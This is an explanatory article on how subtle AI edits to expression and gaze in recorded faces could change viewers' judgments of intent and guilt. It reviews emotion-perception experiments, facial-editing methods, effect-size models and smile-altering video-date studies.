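# How small AI edits to recorded faces change what people think someone intended

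## Recorded faces, judgments of intent and the ways software edits them

Courts, employers, newsrooms and families use photographs, video and audio files as records to settle what happened. People also use records to judge what someone felt or meant to do, which no camera captures. They base much of this on the face, such as a smile at the wrong moment or eyes that turn away from a questioner. A judgment of intent is a viewer's conclusion, right or wrong, about what someone meant to do.

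Software can now make subtle edits to a real recording, changing expression, gaze or timing while leaving the person, the scene and the words in place. Deepfakes, which are better known, are AI-made or AI-altered footage that appears to show someone doing or saying something they did not. The tools overlap and the line between the two is blurred, but a subtle edit is harder to catch by ordinary checking because the place, date and words are all correct.

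Psychologists have mostly studied the effects of such changes one part at a time. Some alter a face and ask what emotion people see, some show people a defendant and ask for a verdict, and some doctor a picture and test memory weeks later. No one appears to have combined, in a single experiment, a covert AI edit of expression, a recording offered as evidence and a verdict on intent.

### From a face on a screen to a verdict

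In an invented case, cash is missing from a shop, and a camera records 40 seconds of a manager questioning one of the workers. There are three versions of the clip. In the original, the worker looks at the manager and her face barely moves. In the second, software has slightly raised the corners of her mouth while she answers. In the third, it has turned her gaze away from the manager. Her words, her voice and the room are the same in all three.

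A viewer of the second version first sees the lifted mouth. She reads it as an emotion, perhaps amusement or contempt, and from that emotion infers an intention, such as that the worker is hiding something or enjoys getting away with it. She then judges the worker's guilt or the threat he poses, which may lead to a dismissal or a call to the police. Some weeks later, she may remember the worker in the interview as a smirking thief. The edit changes only the pixels, so any effect it has on the verdict comes through the viewer's interpretation.

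Researchers disagree about the order of the early steps. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) sets out a theory that observers first infer appraisals, meaning how the person is sizing up the situation, and only then name an emotion. The manager could conclude "she does not find this threatening" before thinking of the word "amused". Some viewers may skip the emotion. According to the review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), Himba people in Namibia and Hadza people in Tanzania often describe a wide-eyed, gasping face by its action ("looking"). Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea take the same face as a sign that the person means to attack, while Western viewers see fear. These findings matter for edits because the same movement led different viewers to infer nearly opposite intentions.

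Barrett and colleagues point out that jurors and judges routinely use facial movements to assess guilt and remorse, and that defendants who look untrustworthy receive harsher sentences. They cite US Supreme Court Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote in 1992 of the need to "know the heart and mind of the offender".

### Why viewers can agree and still be wrong

Barrett and colleagues tested what they call the common view, which holds that people show six emotions on their faces, such as anger with a scowl and happiness with a smile, reliably enough for a viewer to infer the emotion from the face. This is a reverse inference, from a facial movement to its cause, so the viewer needs p(emotion | face), the probability of the emotion given the face. Studies that film people during emotional episodes instead measure p(face | emotion), how often people who feel the emotion make the expected face.

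That second figure is low. The review reports a pooled analysis of 76 studies, with 4,487 participants, of how people's faces move when something makes them feel an emotion. The expected face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% for single emotions. The strength of the expected face correlated with other measures of the emotion at 0.31 on average. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced the full smile, with raised cheeks and creased eyes, that many researchers had thought a sign of real happiness. All eight in the first study did so while interacting with other people.

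Estimating how likely an emotion is from a face also requires knowing how often people make that face when they don't feel the emotion, which most studies do not report. Suppose that 30% of workers in interviews like the one in the shop are angry, and that 22% of the angry ones scowl. If 5% of the others also scowl, a scowling worker has a 65% chance of being angry. If 20% of the others scowl, because of concentration, worry or a bright lamp, the chance is 32%. The viewer cannot tell from the clip which rate applies.

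Viewers nevertheless agree with one another fairly well, at least when researchers give them a short list of emotion words to choose from. Most of the evidence for "recognition" comes from this method, and 95% of the 87 studies in one pooled analysis used it alone. When people in industrialised countries supply their own words, agreement drops to weak or moderate, and when researchers pair a scowling face with a different story, people call it "determined" or "puzzled". Barrett and colleagues advise readers of this literature to replace the word "accuracy" with "agreement". If twelve people all see contempt in the shop worker's smile, their agreement shows that they share a convention about smiles, but not that she felt contempt.

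Context also changes how people read a face. Lisa Feldman Barrett's *Context Reconsidered* includes a tight crop of a woman's face whose emotional meaning changes once the reader learns that it is Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 U.S. Open. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) reports on actors who posed in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions. Only fear, happiness and surprise came with a moderately reliable set of facial movements. Raters who saw the faces alone judged them differently from raters who were also given the scenarios.

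Jessica Tracy and her co-authors dispute how far the review goes. In a published commentary, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, they reply that most scientists find facial expressions meaningful even without a one-to-one match to six emotions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) gives some support to that reply. It used software to analyse 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to what they saw, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that tracked differences in emotional experience. Faces probably do convey more than a test limited to six emotions can detect. But a pattern across tens of thousands of videos is weak evidence for a conclusion about one woman in one clip, and the two sides agree on that more than their titles suggest.

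An altered smile can do harm even though facial expressions are only weakly linked to feelings, because the effect of an edit depends on what viewers believe about smiles, and viewers largely agree about that. An editor only has to match those shared beliefs to make a face look "happy" or "sly".

### How software edits a recorded face

The oldest method in current use moves the corners of the mouth. Software finds landmarks on the face, such as the lip corners and the edges of the eyes, shifts some of them, and bends the image so that the skin around each point follows. *Face Warp*, part of the CLEESE package for generating faces for psychology experiments, applies small shifts to chosen landmarks and uses an algorithm called Moving Least Squares to spread the deformation through the picture. Arias, Roebel and Aucouturier (2020) built a version of the method that runs in real time on video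 and sound together. It tracks the eyes and lip corners, stretches their positions by an adjustable amount, changes the "smile" in the voice to match, and preserves identity, timing and content. Researchers have since added a similar warp to a platform for live video calls. Because the method only moves pixels already in the frame, it cannot part closed lips to show teeth.

Neural networks removed that limit. In re-enactment, a network makes one face perform the movements of a face in another recording, called the driving video. *ExpPortrait* (2026) describes the usual task as starting from a single portrait and producing a new video in which that person copies the driver's poses and expressions. This is not well suited to subtle edits of a recording, which should change only the expression, because it changes head movement too.

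Two methods from 2021 could change the emotion in videos of faces, but both required a lot from the user. Solanki and Roussos (2021), in *Deep Semantic Manipulation of Facial Videos*, let a user choose an emotion, its strength, and when it started and ended, but their method needed more than an hour and a half of other footage of each person. Paraperas Papantoniou, Filntisis and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Emotion Director*, changed the emotion of a speaking actor while keeping jaw movement synchronized with the original speech.

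By March 2026 the requirements had shrunk to the clip and a driving video. Liang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *PerformRecast*, built a tool for film and animation studios that edits expression in existing footage, and they count any change to identity, head pose, camera motion or background as a failure. The central idea fits in one line. The network represents a face as a set of 49 points, and computes their position in each frame as

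x = s · ((c + δ) · R) + t

where c is the resting shape of the person's face, δ the displacement that the expression adds, R the rotation of the head, and s and t the scale and position in the frame. Earlier systems rotated the head first and added the expression afterwards, so that traces of head movement leaked into δ. Liang and colleagues add the expression first and rotate the result, as happens with a real head. To edit a clip, the software keeps c, R, s and t from the original and swaps in δ from the driving video. In a second mode it keeps the original expression and adds the driver's change on top, which is the mode one would choose for the shop worker's slight smile. A further network then paints the frame. Because a moving face can slip against the hair and neck around it, the researchers also trained the system on the face and its surroundings separately.

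Photographs are even easier to edit. *PixelSmile* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets users adjust the strength of an expression. It converts two written prompts, one for a neutral face and one for the target expression, into lists of numbers, and moves from the first to the second by an adjustable fraction. At zero the face is neutral, at one it shows the full expression, and higher values exaggerate it. The strength a user requested and the strength in the resulting picture correlated at 0.81 for the six basic emotions, compared with 0.56 for the best competing tool. General-purpose image editors already did fairly well at producing the requested basic emotion, succeeding in 84% of attempts for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 80% for OpenAI's GPT-Image, compared with 86% for PixelSmile. These scores call for some caution because another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, did the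 grading and Nano Banana Pro had produced the training pictures. Ordinary users had similar tools earlier. *Let's put a smile on that face* (2023), a study of portrait aesthetics, used the Neural Filters in Adobe Photoshop to make closed-lip smiles.

Gaze redirection software changes where a recorded person appears to look. Its familiar commercial form, gaze correction, redraws the eyes so that the person appears to look at the camera, but the same technique can make them look away. Early methods warped the pixels of the eye region, often with unconvincing results. *Roll Your Eyes* (2025) explains that a realistic change has to move the eyelids and the muscles around the eye along with the eyeball. *RTGaze* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes one picture and two gaze angles, up-down and left-right, builds a three-dimensional model of the face with the eyes in the new position, and renders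 a picture from it. This takes 0.061 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card, so the 1,200 frames of a 40-second clip would take a little over a minute. The earlier three-dimensional methods took about a minute per image. Because *RTGaze* handles each image separately, someone editing a video would still have to keep the eyes steady from frame to frame.

Other edits are not meant to change anyone's expression. Best-face merging starts from a burst of group photographs. Software lines up the shots, finds each person's face in all of them, picks the one with open eyes or the widest smile, and blends it into a base picture. Every face is real, but the picture shows a moment that never happened, and people who appear to smile together may have smiled a second apart. Phone features that replace faces work this way.

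AI enhancement adds predicted detail to degraded images. A network trained on pairs of sharp and degraded pictures learns to predict the sharp version. If a mouth is only a dozen pixels wide in a security camera image, many different mouths fit those pixels. The network generates a likely one but cannot recover the actual one. Frame interpolation adds predicted frames to video. Software estimates how everything moved between two neighbouring frames and generates one or more frames in between, so that footage at 15 frames per second plays smoothly at 30. Half of those frames are then estimates. A brief expression that came and went between two real frames stays lost, and a hesitant change of expression can become a smooth one.

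*FacEDiT* (2025) goes further and regenerates a whole stretch of a talking face from the speech and the motion before and after it. The new stretch can be longer or shorter than the original. The method is meant to change what a speaker says, so it falls outside the definition of a subtle edit, but it would work equally well for lengthening a pause before an answer.

The measurements in these technical papers cover picture quality, likeness to the original person, and whether the edit produced the requested expression or gaze. They relate to the first step, the visible movement.

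### Effect size, and why a small shift can matter

Researchers who test the later steps usually report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual scores. Suppose viewers of the original clip rate the worker's guilt at 50 out of 100 on average, viewers of the smile version rate it at 54, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20. Then d = (54 − 50) / 20 = 0.2. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

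A shift of 4 points on a 100-point scale can change verdicts, because a verdict is a yes or a no. In a simple model, viewers' ratings of the worker's guilt follow a normal distribution, and a viewer convicts if their rating is above a fixed threshold. If half of viewers would convict before the edit, the threshold is at the average. If the edit then raises every rating by 0.2 standard deviations, 58% would convict. In general, if a share p would convict before the edit and the edit raises every rating by d standard deviations, the share afterwards is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution that falls below a given point.

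| Would convict on the original | After a shift of d = 0.2 | After a shift of d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 22% |
| 50% | 58% | 69% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |

The change in percentage points is greatest where opinion is evenly split. It is smaller where few people would convict, but an effect of d = 0.5 still more than doubles their number.

Groups can magnify the shift. If twelve people judge independently and each has an even chance of convicting, a first vote produces a majority for guilt 39% of the time. If each has a 58% chance, this rises to 61%. Real jurors then deliberate, which may correct the error or reinforce it.

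These calculations assume that judgments are normally distributed, with the same spread before and after the edit. They also assume that the edit shifts every viewer's judgment by the same amount, though some people will not notice a smile and others will focus on it. Finally, they assume that the threshold stays fixed, so a viewer who grows more suspicious does not also require more proof.

The calculation also assumes that d describes the judgment of guilt itself, but many experiments measure an earlier judgment, such as how happy or trustworthy a face looks. The effect on guilt is usually smaller. If the edit raises the worker's apparent smugness by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of smugness raises perceived guilt by 0.3, guilt shifts by 0.15 standard deviations. The share of managers who blame her then rises from 50% to 56%, rather than to the 69% that a 0.5 shift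 in guilt would produce. The edit can also reduce suspicion. A manager who takes the raised smile for friendliness will suspect the worker less, and a shift of 0.2 in that direction lowers the share who blame her from 50% to 42%.

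## Experiments with still faces: expression, gaze and perceived threat

The shop manager has to see an expression on the worker's face before blaming the worker for it. Psychologists have long studied this step by changing one thing about a photographed or computer-generated face and comparing how people judge the two versions. Participants named or rated emotions, or judged how dominant or sincere a face looked. None of them watched a recording offered as evidence or decided what anyone had meant to do.

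### Changing one feature and keeping the rest

In a typical experiment, the researcher takes a photograph of someone looking into the camera and makes a second version in which the eyes point to one side but the mouth, brows and lighting stay the same. For *Eye gaze influences working memory for happy but not angry faces*, Jackson did this to photographs of six men by moving the iris and pupil in an ordinary image editor and blending the edges. Such edits can make the eyes look lifeless, so other researchers photograph people who are actually looking away. This looks more natural, but *Emotional Gaze* (2021) notes that other facial muscles may move with the eyes.

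Researchers collect ratings (how angry is this person, from 1 to 7?), labels chosen from a short list, or the time people take to choose. Reaction times are sensitive, but they are less useful than the other two for studying edited recordings. Ganel, Goshen-Gottstein and Goodale (2005), in *Interactions between the processing of gaze direction and facial expression*, asked 40 students to press one button for a smiling face and another for an angry one. In some blocks of trials the eyes always pointed the same way, and in others their direction varied. The students took 41 milliseconds longer on average when gaze varied, so they could not ignore it. The slowing disappeared when the faces were upside down, which suggests that people read an expression from the whole face at once. But the students gave the right answer on 97.9% of all trials, so varying the gaze slowed their judgments but rarely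 changed them.

### The shared signal hypothesis

Anger and joy are associated with approaching someone, and fear and sadness with avoiding them. Looking at a person also signals approach, and looking away signals avoidance. According to the shared signal hypothesis, gaze strengthens a perceived emotion when the two signals match. An angry face should therefore look angrier when its eyes meet the viewer's, and a frightened face more frightened when its eyes turn aside.

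Adams and Kleck (2003), in *Perceived Gaze Direction and the Processing of Facial Displays of Emotion*, first tested the idea with reaction times. In one study people sorted faces as angry or fearful, and in the other as joyful or sad. They recognised anger and joy faster when the eyes looked at them, and fear and sadness faster when the eyes looked away.

The later work is more relevant to edited recordings because it measured which emotions people saw in a face rather than how fast they saw them. *Effects of direct and averted gaze* (Adams and Kleck, 2005) reports three studies, which Tufts University describes in a blog post, *The “look and feel” of social interactions*. In the first, participants saw neutral faces, half with direct gaze and half with averted gaze, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely each person was to feel anger, fear, sadness and joy. They attributed more anger and joy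 to the faces with direct gaze, and more fear and sadness to those with averted gaze. The second study used faces that blended anger with fear. Participants tended to see anger in these faces when the gaze was direct and fear when it was averted. In the third, which used full expressions, gaze changed how intense the emotion looked, in the same pattern.

People in recordings seldom wear a full, posed expression, so the results for neutral and blended faces matter most here. In the first study, participants rated what someone tends to feel, with only the eyes to judge by. If the shop worker's face is merely tense, the result for blends implies that she would look more hostile with her eyes on the viewer and more frightened with them turned away, and a manager could hold either impression against her.

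Adams and Kleck also raised another explanation: gaze may not be a separate signal, and people may simply expect certain eye positions to come with certain expressions. *Beyond shared signals* (Semyonov, Ziv-El and colleagues, 2019) tested this by asking 31 students to build expressions on a computer avatar, without mentioning gaze. For sadness, 25 made the avatar look down, but only one did so for anger and one for fear. A downward look seems to be part of most people's mental picture of a sad face. On this account, an edit works by making a face look more or less like the viewer's mental picture of an expression, whether or not gaze signals approach or avoidance.

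### Why the results for gaze do not agree

Bindemann, Burton and Langton (2008), in *How do eye gaze and facial expression interact?*, re-examined the 2003 and 2005 claims in six experiments and mostly got a different answer. In the first three, people sorted faces as happy or sad, or as angry or fearful. Averted gaze made them worse at sorting every expression, including fear and sadness, which it should have helped if the earlier claims were right. A fourth experiment, in which people rated all four emotions, gave the same result. The last two showed that the earlier advantage for averted gaze depended on the particular faces and task used. In a further test with 19 people, averted gaze slowed the choice between happy and sad by 37 milliseconds for happy faces and 22 for sad ones. Bindemann and colleagues suggested that averted gaze might not help with fear because a frightened face shows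 a strip of white above the iris, which disappears as the eyes turn sideways.

Semyonov and colleagues then found that the direction of the averted gaze matters. They took 144 of the avatar expressions, gave each one direct, sideways and downward gaze, and asked 26 students to label them from a list of six emotions. The students recognised fear 52% of the time with direct gaze, 38% with sideways gaze and 21% with downward gaze. The drop from direct to sideways gaze (d = 0.74) runs against the hypothesis. Students often mistook fear for sadness when the gaze was downward. They recognised sadness best with downward gaze (80%), followed by direct (71%) and sideways gaze (66%). Sideways gaze made no difference for anger.

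In another experiment, 62 people rated how sad computer-generated faces looked while the researchers varied gaze and eyelids separately. Lowering the eyes raised the rating from 5.09 to 5.45 on a ten-point scale (d = 0.21). Nearly closing the lids raised it from 4.73 to 5.88 (d = 0.68). A realistic gaze edit has to move the eyelids along with the eyes, so an editor who only meant to lower someone's gaze could make the person look much sadder.

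The *Emotional Gaze* experiments, with Chinese students, contradict a different part of the hypothesis, its prediction about anger. In the first, 44 students rated photographs of people with neutral faces. Averted gaze raised perceived anger from 1.94 to 2.51 on a seven-point scale, in the opposite direction from the prediction. The effect size, calculated from the published means and spreads, is d = 0.75, the largest effect of gaze on perceived anger among the experiments in this section. Averted gaze also raised perceived fear (d = 0.30) and lowered perceived joy (d = 0.23). In the second experiment, 37 students rated smiling faces. Smiles with averted gaze looked less joyful than those with direct gaze (d = 0.40), more fearful (d = 0.55) and somewhat angrier (d = 0.31). The paper offers culture as one explanation, since in many East Asian settings an angry person may look away to avoid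 open confrontation. But the models moved their own eyes for the photographs, so other parts of their faces may have changed too.

Jackson's results also suggest that averted gaze changes how people interpret a smile. Participants looked at two faces for two seconds and, a second later, judged whether a third face matched either of them. They remembered smiling men better when the men had looked away, with d = 0.30 among 30 students and d = 0.73 among 35. For angry men, gaze made no difference (d = 0.08 and 0.01). Jackson suggests that people attend more to a smile with averted eyes because it is ambiguous and might be a threat. However, the experiment measured memory for identity, and Jackson did not ask participants whether the smiles looked threatening.

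The more recent *Is Emotion Perception Altered by Gaze Direction, Gender Appearance, and Gender Identity* (van der Wel, Prodanova and colleagues, 2024) supports the hypothesis for anger. The researchers tested 74 people and analysed data from 68. Each person rated 192 photographs from very fearful (−5) to very angry (+5). Angry faces looked angrier with direct gaze, neutral faces looked slightly angrier with averted gaze, and gaze had no reliable effect on fearful faces. The overall pattern was modest, accounting for roughly a tenth of the relevant variation in ratings (η² = 0.097). The researchers discarded every trial on which someone rated a fearful face as angry or an angry face as fearful, treating these ratings as slips. The data can therefore show whether an emotion looked stronger or weaker, but not whether an edit can turn fear into anger.

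In *Eye believe you*, Haile, Palermo and colleagues (2026) tested how gaze affects whether emotions on computer-generated faces look genuine. After 70 people helped choose the faces, 150 others rated how believable each expression was. The eyes either met the viewer's or turned away by five increasing amounts, sideways for anger and fear and downwards for happiness and sadness. Anger and happiness were most believable with direct gaze, and sadness became more believable as the eyes turned further down. The believability of fear did not change. A second study with 64 people repeated the result for sadness and found that looking sideways made it less believable. Petrova (2026) reports in *How eye contact shapes the believability of computer-generated faces* that participants also rated the intensity of each expression, so that the researchers could separate intensity from sincerity.

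Believability is arguably the more important measure for recordings, because people who watch a defendant or an employee often want to know whether the regret is real. The avatar results suggest that someone could make a sad face look insincere by turning the eyes from the floor to the wall. Haile and colleagues showed only faces with White European features, and only to participants who grew up in majority-White European countries, so the result may not hold for other faces or viewers.

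The table gives the direction of gaze that made each emotion look stronger or more believable, or that made it easier to recognise.

| Experiments | Anger | Happiness | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and Kleck, 2003 and 2005 | direct | direct | averted | averted |
| Bindemann and colleagues, first four experiments | direct | direct | direct | direct |
| Semyonov and colleagues, labelling avatars | direct or sideways | no reliable difference | direct | downward |
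| *Emotional Gaze*, neutral and smiling faces | averted | direct | averted | no difference reported |
| van der Wel and colleagues, angry and fearful faces | direct | not tested | no reliable difference | not tested |
| Haile and colleagues, believability | direct | direct | no reliable difference | downward |

The results are most consistent for happiness and least consistent for fear. Other studies are divided in the same way. Sander, Grandjean and colleagues (2007), in *Interaction effects of perceived gaze direction and dynamic facial expression*, found the predicted pattern for anger and fear with moving synthetic faces. *Facial Expressions of Threat Influence Perceived Gaze Direction in 8 Year-Olds*, however, lists several failures to find that averted gaze helps people see fear.

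One likely reason for the disagreement is that gaze matters most when the expression is weak or ambiguous. Semyonov and colleagues give this as the first explanation for their own results, since their sad avatars were fairly clear. This explanation would also fit the large effect for neutral faces in *Emotional Gaze*. If it is right, gaze edits would have the most influence on the mild, mixed expressions that cameras usually record. But the experiments found opposite effects on neutral faces. Averted gaze made them look less angry to Adams and Kleck's participants, and angrier to van der Wel's and to the Chinese students. So someone who turned a worker's eyes away to make her look hostile could not be sure of the result without knowing who would watch.

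It is also unclear whether gaze changes what people see or only how they label it. *Gaze direction biases emotion categorisation in schizophrenia* distinguishes a sensitivity account, in which gaze makes anger easier to tell apart from fear, from a bias account, in which the face looks the same but the viewer needs less evidence to answer "angry". The threshold calculation in the previous section assumed that an edit changes the rating but not the threshold. If gaze works through bias, it could lower the threshold for calling someone angry, and none of these experiments measured whether the threshold for blaming the person also changes.

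Expression also affects where a person seems to be looking. In *Facial Expressions of Threat Influence Perceived Gaze Direction in 8 Year-Olds*, both adults and children accepted a wider range of eye positions as "looking at me" when the face was angry than when it was neutral. An edit that lowered only the brows could therefore make a person who was looking past viewers seem to stare at them.

### Neutral faces that look threatening

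A face can look threatening without any expression. *A Facial-Action Imposter* (Witkower and Tracy, 2019) reports five studies with 1,517 people in total. A neutral face with its eyes forward looked more dominant with the head tilted down than with it level. Seen from the front, a lowered head makes the eyebrows look lower and more V-shaped, as if the person were scowling, although no facial muscle has moved.

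The Association for Psychological Science's *Downward Head Tilt Can Make People Seem More Dominant* describes how Witkower and Tracy tested this explanation. People still rated the tilted heads as more dominant when they saw only the eyes and eyebrows, but not when those were hidden and the rest of the face was visible. Dominance is not the same as threat, but people associate the cue with anger. Re-enactment software that copies head pose along with expression could produce the cue by accident. So could a landmark warp that shifted the inner ends of the eyebrows by a few pixels, though Witkower and Tracy did not test eyebrows edited in this way.

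Some people's faces slightly resemble an emotional expression even when neutral. In *Structural resemblance to emotional expressions predicts evaluation of emotionally neutral faces*, Said, Sebe and Todorov (2009) asked people to judge neutral faces on various traits, then ran the same photographs through software trained to detect emotional expressions. The software found that faces people judged threatening resembled anger, and faces they judged positively resembled happiness. The researchers concluded that people read slight resemblances as emotion and then mistake the emotion for character. This is a correlation across different faces, so it cannot show that adding a trace of anger to one face would make that person look threatening. However, it fits the neutral-face result of Adams and Kleck, who changed a feature and found that the traits people attributed also changed.

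Todorov and Porter (2014), in *Misleading First Impressions*, provide a comparison for all of these effects. They collected several photographs of each person and asked for first impressions of each picture. For a variety of judgments, impressions differed at least as much between pictures of one person as between different people. People also chose different pictures of the same person for a dating site than for a political campaign, and the choice biased viewers who saw a picture for only 40 milliseconds.

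So a record can mislead even if no one has edited it. Whoever prints a single frame of the shop's clip for the disciplinary file also chooses the impression it gives. A covert edit can go further and create an impression that no frame in the original would have given. If someone had edited the clip as well, a colleague who checked the printed frame against it would find the same frame there.

### Whose face looks angry

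Hugenberg and Bodenhausen (2003), in *Facing Prejudice*, showed European American participants short animations in which the expression on a Black or a White face gradually changed. In one study the face began angry, and participants indicated when the anger had gone. In the other, they indicated when anger appeared. The researchers also measured prejudice with direct questions and an indirect test of automatic associations. Participants with stronger prejudice on the indirect test saw anger last longer and appear sooner on Black faces. Scores on this test did not predict how participants read White faces, and answers to the direct questions did not predict how they read Black or White faces.

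These were small studies with computer-made faces. They found a correlation between viewers' scores and their perceptions, which does not mean that every White viewer sees more anger in Black faces. *Ambiguity in Social Categorization*, a 2004 follow-up by the same two researchers, found that participants with stronger prejudice on the indirect test were more likely to classify a racially ambiguous face as Black when it looked hostile, but not when it looked happy. This agrees with the first result but is not an independent replication, because it measures something different and comes from the same researchers.

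Van der Wel and colleagues found that words alone can change how angry a face looks. Before each set of photographs, participants read whether the person was male or female, and cisgender or transgender. The computer assigned the cisgender or transgender label at random. Men labelled transgender looked angrier than men labelled cisgender (2.88 against 2.62 on the five-point anger side of the scale), while women labelled transgender looked less angry than women labelled cisgender (2.41 against 2.67). Each difference has a d of about 0.3, similar to several of the gaze effects above.

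In the threshold model from the previous section, the same small shift adds more convictions where half of viewers would already convict than where few would. So the same edit can do more harm to people whom viewers already regard with more suspicion. Black defendants judged by prejudiced viewers are the obvious example, if seeing more anger also leads those viewers to suspect more guilt. This is an inference from separate findings, because none of these experiments compared the same edit on Black and White faces. An edit might also have less effect on a face that already looks angry to the viewer.

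### What a face on its own leaves out

Most of these experiments show a face without any context, but the manager knows that cash is missing, hears the worker's answers and may have known her for years. Earlier examples showed how much a story changes what people see in a face, and in van der Wel's experiment labels of a couple of words also changed it. The manager's knowledge could outweigh the effect of a small edit. It could also strengthen that effect, because a slight smile may mean little until the viewer knows what the question was. Rating scales hide some of this, because people who are asked how angry a face looks will give a number even if they would not otherwise have thought about anger.

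In nearly all of this work, "direct" gaze means that the person looks at the viewer. In Haile and colleagues' experiment, a chin rest kept participants' eyes level with the avatar's, and a cross flashed between the avatar's eyes just before each face appeared. But in security footage from a back office, the worker looks at the manager, and whoever watches the clip later sees her from the side or from above. If an angry face looks angrier because it makes eye contact with the viewer, the effect may be much weaker in such a clip. Ganel and colleagues included a condition in which the eyes always pointed left or right, and students were still 46 milliseconds slower to judge expression when the direction varied. So gaze has some influence even without eye contact, but the experiment does not show whether it makes anyone look guiltier.

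Still pictures also leave out timing. In *The semantics of gaze in person perception*, viewers watched videos of people listening in conversation and consistently saw the listeners as more restless when their gaze and blinks changed faster. Photographs can't show this cue, which software can alter. The next section covers studies that use moving faces to examine gaze in video calls and interviews.

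Most participants judged the same face many times in different versions. Van der Wel's participants saw each model six times in a row, with two gaze directions and three expressions. That may have drawn their attention to the eyes, which would exaggerate the effect of gaze. *Emotional Gaze* notes that people may also remember their earlier rating and repeat it, which would understate the effect. Someone watching a recording sees one version and does not know that another exists, so neither problem would apply.

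Some criticisms of screen experiments matter less for the study of recordings than for psychology in general. The Tufts University post describes a 2008 study by Hietanen and colleagues in which direct and averted gaze produced different bodily responses only when viewers faced a live person, not a photograph. Pasqualette and Kulke (2023), in *Effects of emotional content on social inhibition of gaze*, found that people in a waiting room looked more often and for longer at a person on a screen than at the same person sitting in the room. Both results are reasons to be cautious about applying laboratory findings to conversation. But courts and employers also watch recordings on screens, where they can study a face for longer than would be polite in person.

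Finally, participants received course credit or a few dollars, and their answers had no consequences for them or the people they rated. People with a real decision to make might look more carefully and discount a fleeting expression, or they might search the face for a reason to believe what they already suspect. Ratings of emotion can't show which they would do. Some psychologists have tested whether a smile changes the punishment mock jurors would give, which is closer to a real decision, although the punishments are still hypothetical.

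## Experiments in which software changed a moving face

Few researchers have run experiments in which software altered people's faces as they talked, listened or reacted to one another, and most of that work dates from 2023 or later. Participants went on video dates, rated job applicants, gave money to strangers or guessed how a partner would behave. As with the still faces, none of the experiments involved evidence or a verdict. In one, though, participants judged what another person wanted, partly from a smile that software had changed without their knowledge.

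### Smiles altered during video dates

In *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) arranged video speed dates for 31 single heterosexual people aged 20 to 27, 15 men and 16 women, who were willing to meet a real partner through the experiment. Each had four unscripted four-minute dates, for a total of 60. During every date, software tracked both faces, raised or lowered the smile on each, and sent the altered video to the other person. Nobody saw their own altered face. The calls ran on a platform that *DuckSoup* (Arias-Sarah, 2023) describes as able to change voices too, but the researchers changed only faces in this experiment.

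The software shifted the mouth by a constant amount, whether the person was smiling, talking or listening. An experimenter set the strength at the start so that the change was subtle but visible. Each participant had one date in each of four combinations: both smiles raised, both lowered, only the participant's raised, and only the partner's raised. (When software raised one smile, it lowered the other.)

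Before each date, participants saw a photograph of their partner and answered four questions on a seven-point scale: how much the partner would want to see them again, how much they would want to see the partner, how good the conversation would be, and how much the partner was smiling. They answered the same questions after the date. The researchers calculated the change in each answer, then used a statistical model to remove each person's general tendencies, since some people like everyone they meet and some are liked by everyone. This left each participant's particular reaction to each partner.

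Participants thought a partner was keener to see them again when software had increased that partner's smile (a difference of 0.33 points on the adjusted scores, with a standard error of 0.13). Yet they did not rate these partners as smiling significantly more, although face-tracking software confirmed that the smiles had changed. The researchers then asked three increasingly direct questions, the last of which explained that software had altered some people's smiles and asked participants whether they thought they had seen one. The answers and comments gave no sign that anyone had consciously noticed the changes.

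Whether someone wants to see you again is a question about intention, so this result is closer to a judgment of intent than any of the ratings of still faces. Participants inferred another person's wishes from a smile that the person had not made, apparently without knowing that it had influenced them. A manager who watched the altered shop clip might similarly decide that the worker was pleased with herself without being able to say why. The experiment did not detect a difference in how much people seemed to smile, but with 31 participants it could easily have missed a small one.

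### Why attraction is a separate result

The same experiment is better known for its effect on attraction, which worked differently. Raising the partner's smile did not by itself clearly increase participants' own wish to see the partner again (p = 0.05). Participants felt most attracted when the software raised both smiles, moderately more than when it raised one and lowered the other (d > 0.55). Conversations also received higher ratings when the software changed both smiles in the same direction, even if it lowered them.

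Participants never saw their own altered faces, so the changes could affect them only through their partners, who saw the altered smiles and presumably behaved differently. One measured difference was in men's voices. When men talked to a woman whose smile software had raised rather than lowered, their vocal resonances were higher, the lowest by about 46 hertz. A speaker's expression affects these resonances, and Arias-Sarah and colleagues suggest that the men may have been signalling friendliness. Women's voices did not change in the same way. The couples' happy expressions were more closely synchronised when software had lowered both smiles than when it had raised both, perhaps because people try harder with a partner who seems less keen. The researchers found no evidence that participants copied the altered smiles.

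In an edited recording, nobody in the conversation can respond to the altered face. The manager in the shop clip reacted to the worker's real expression, and the rest of the conversation followed from that. We can therefore learn little about recordings from the attraction result, which depended on both people's faces. The effect on inferred liking is more relevant because it depended on the face that the viewer saw, but it may have come partly from the live exchange. A man who sees a warm smile may become warmer himself, and the woman may then really like him more, which would make his conclusion partly correct.

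Researchers could separate these possibilities by showing the recorded dates to people who had not taken part. Any difference in judgment between viewers of the original and viewers of the altered version would come from the face alone. The researchers recorded both versions of every date, so the recordings for this test already exist.

The small sample is the main reason for caution. The researchers calculated that they needed 33 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect (d = 0.5) in a simple paired comparison, and they aimed for 32. An experiment of this size will often miss small effects, and the effects it does detect tend to look larger than they are. The 60 dates were also split among four combinations, leaving only about 15 for each.

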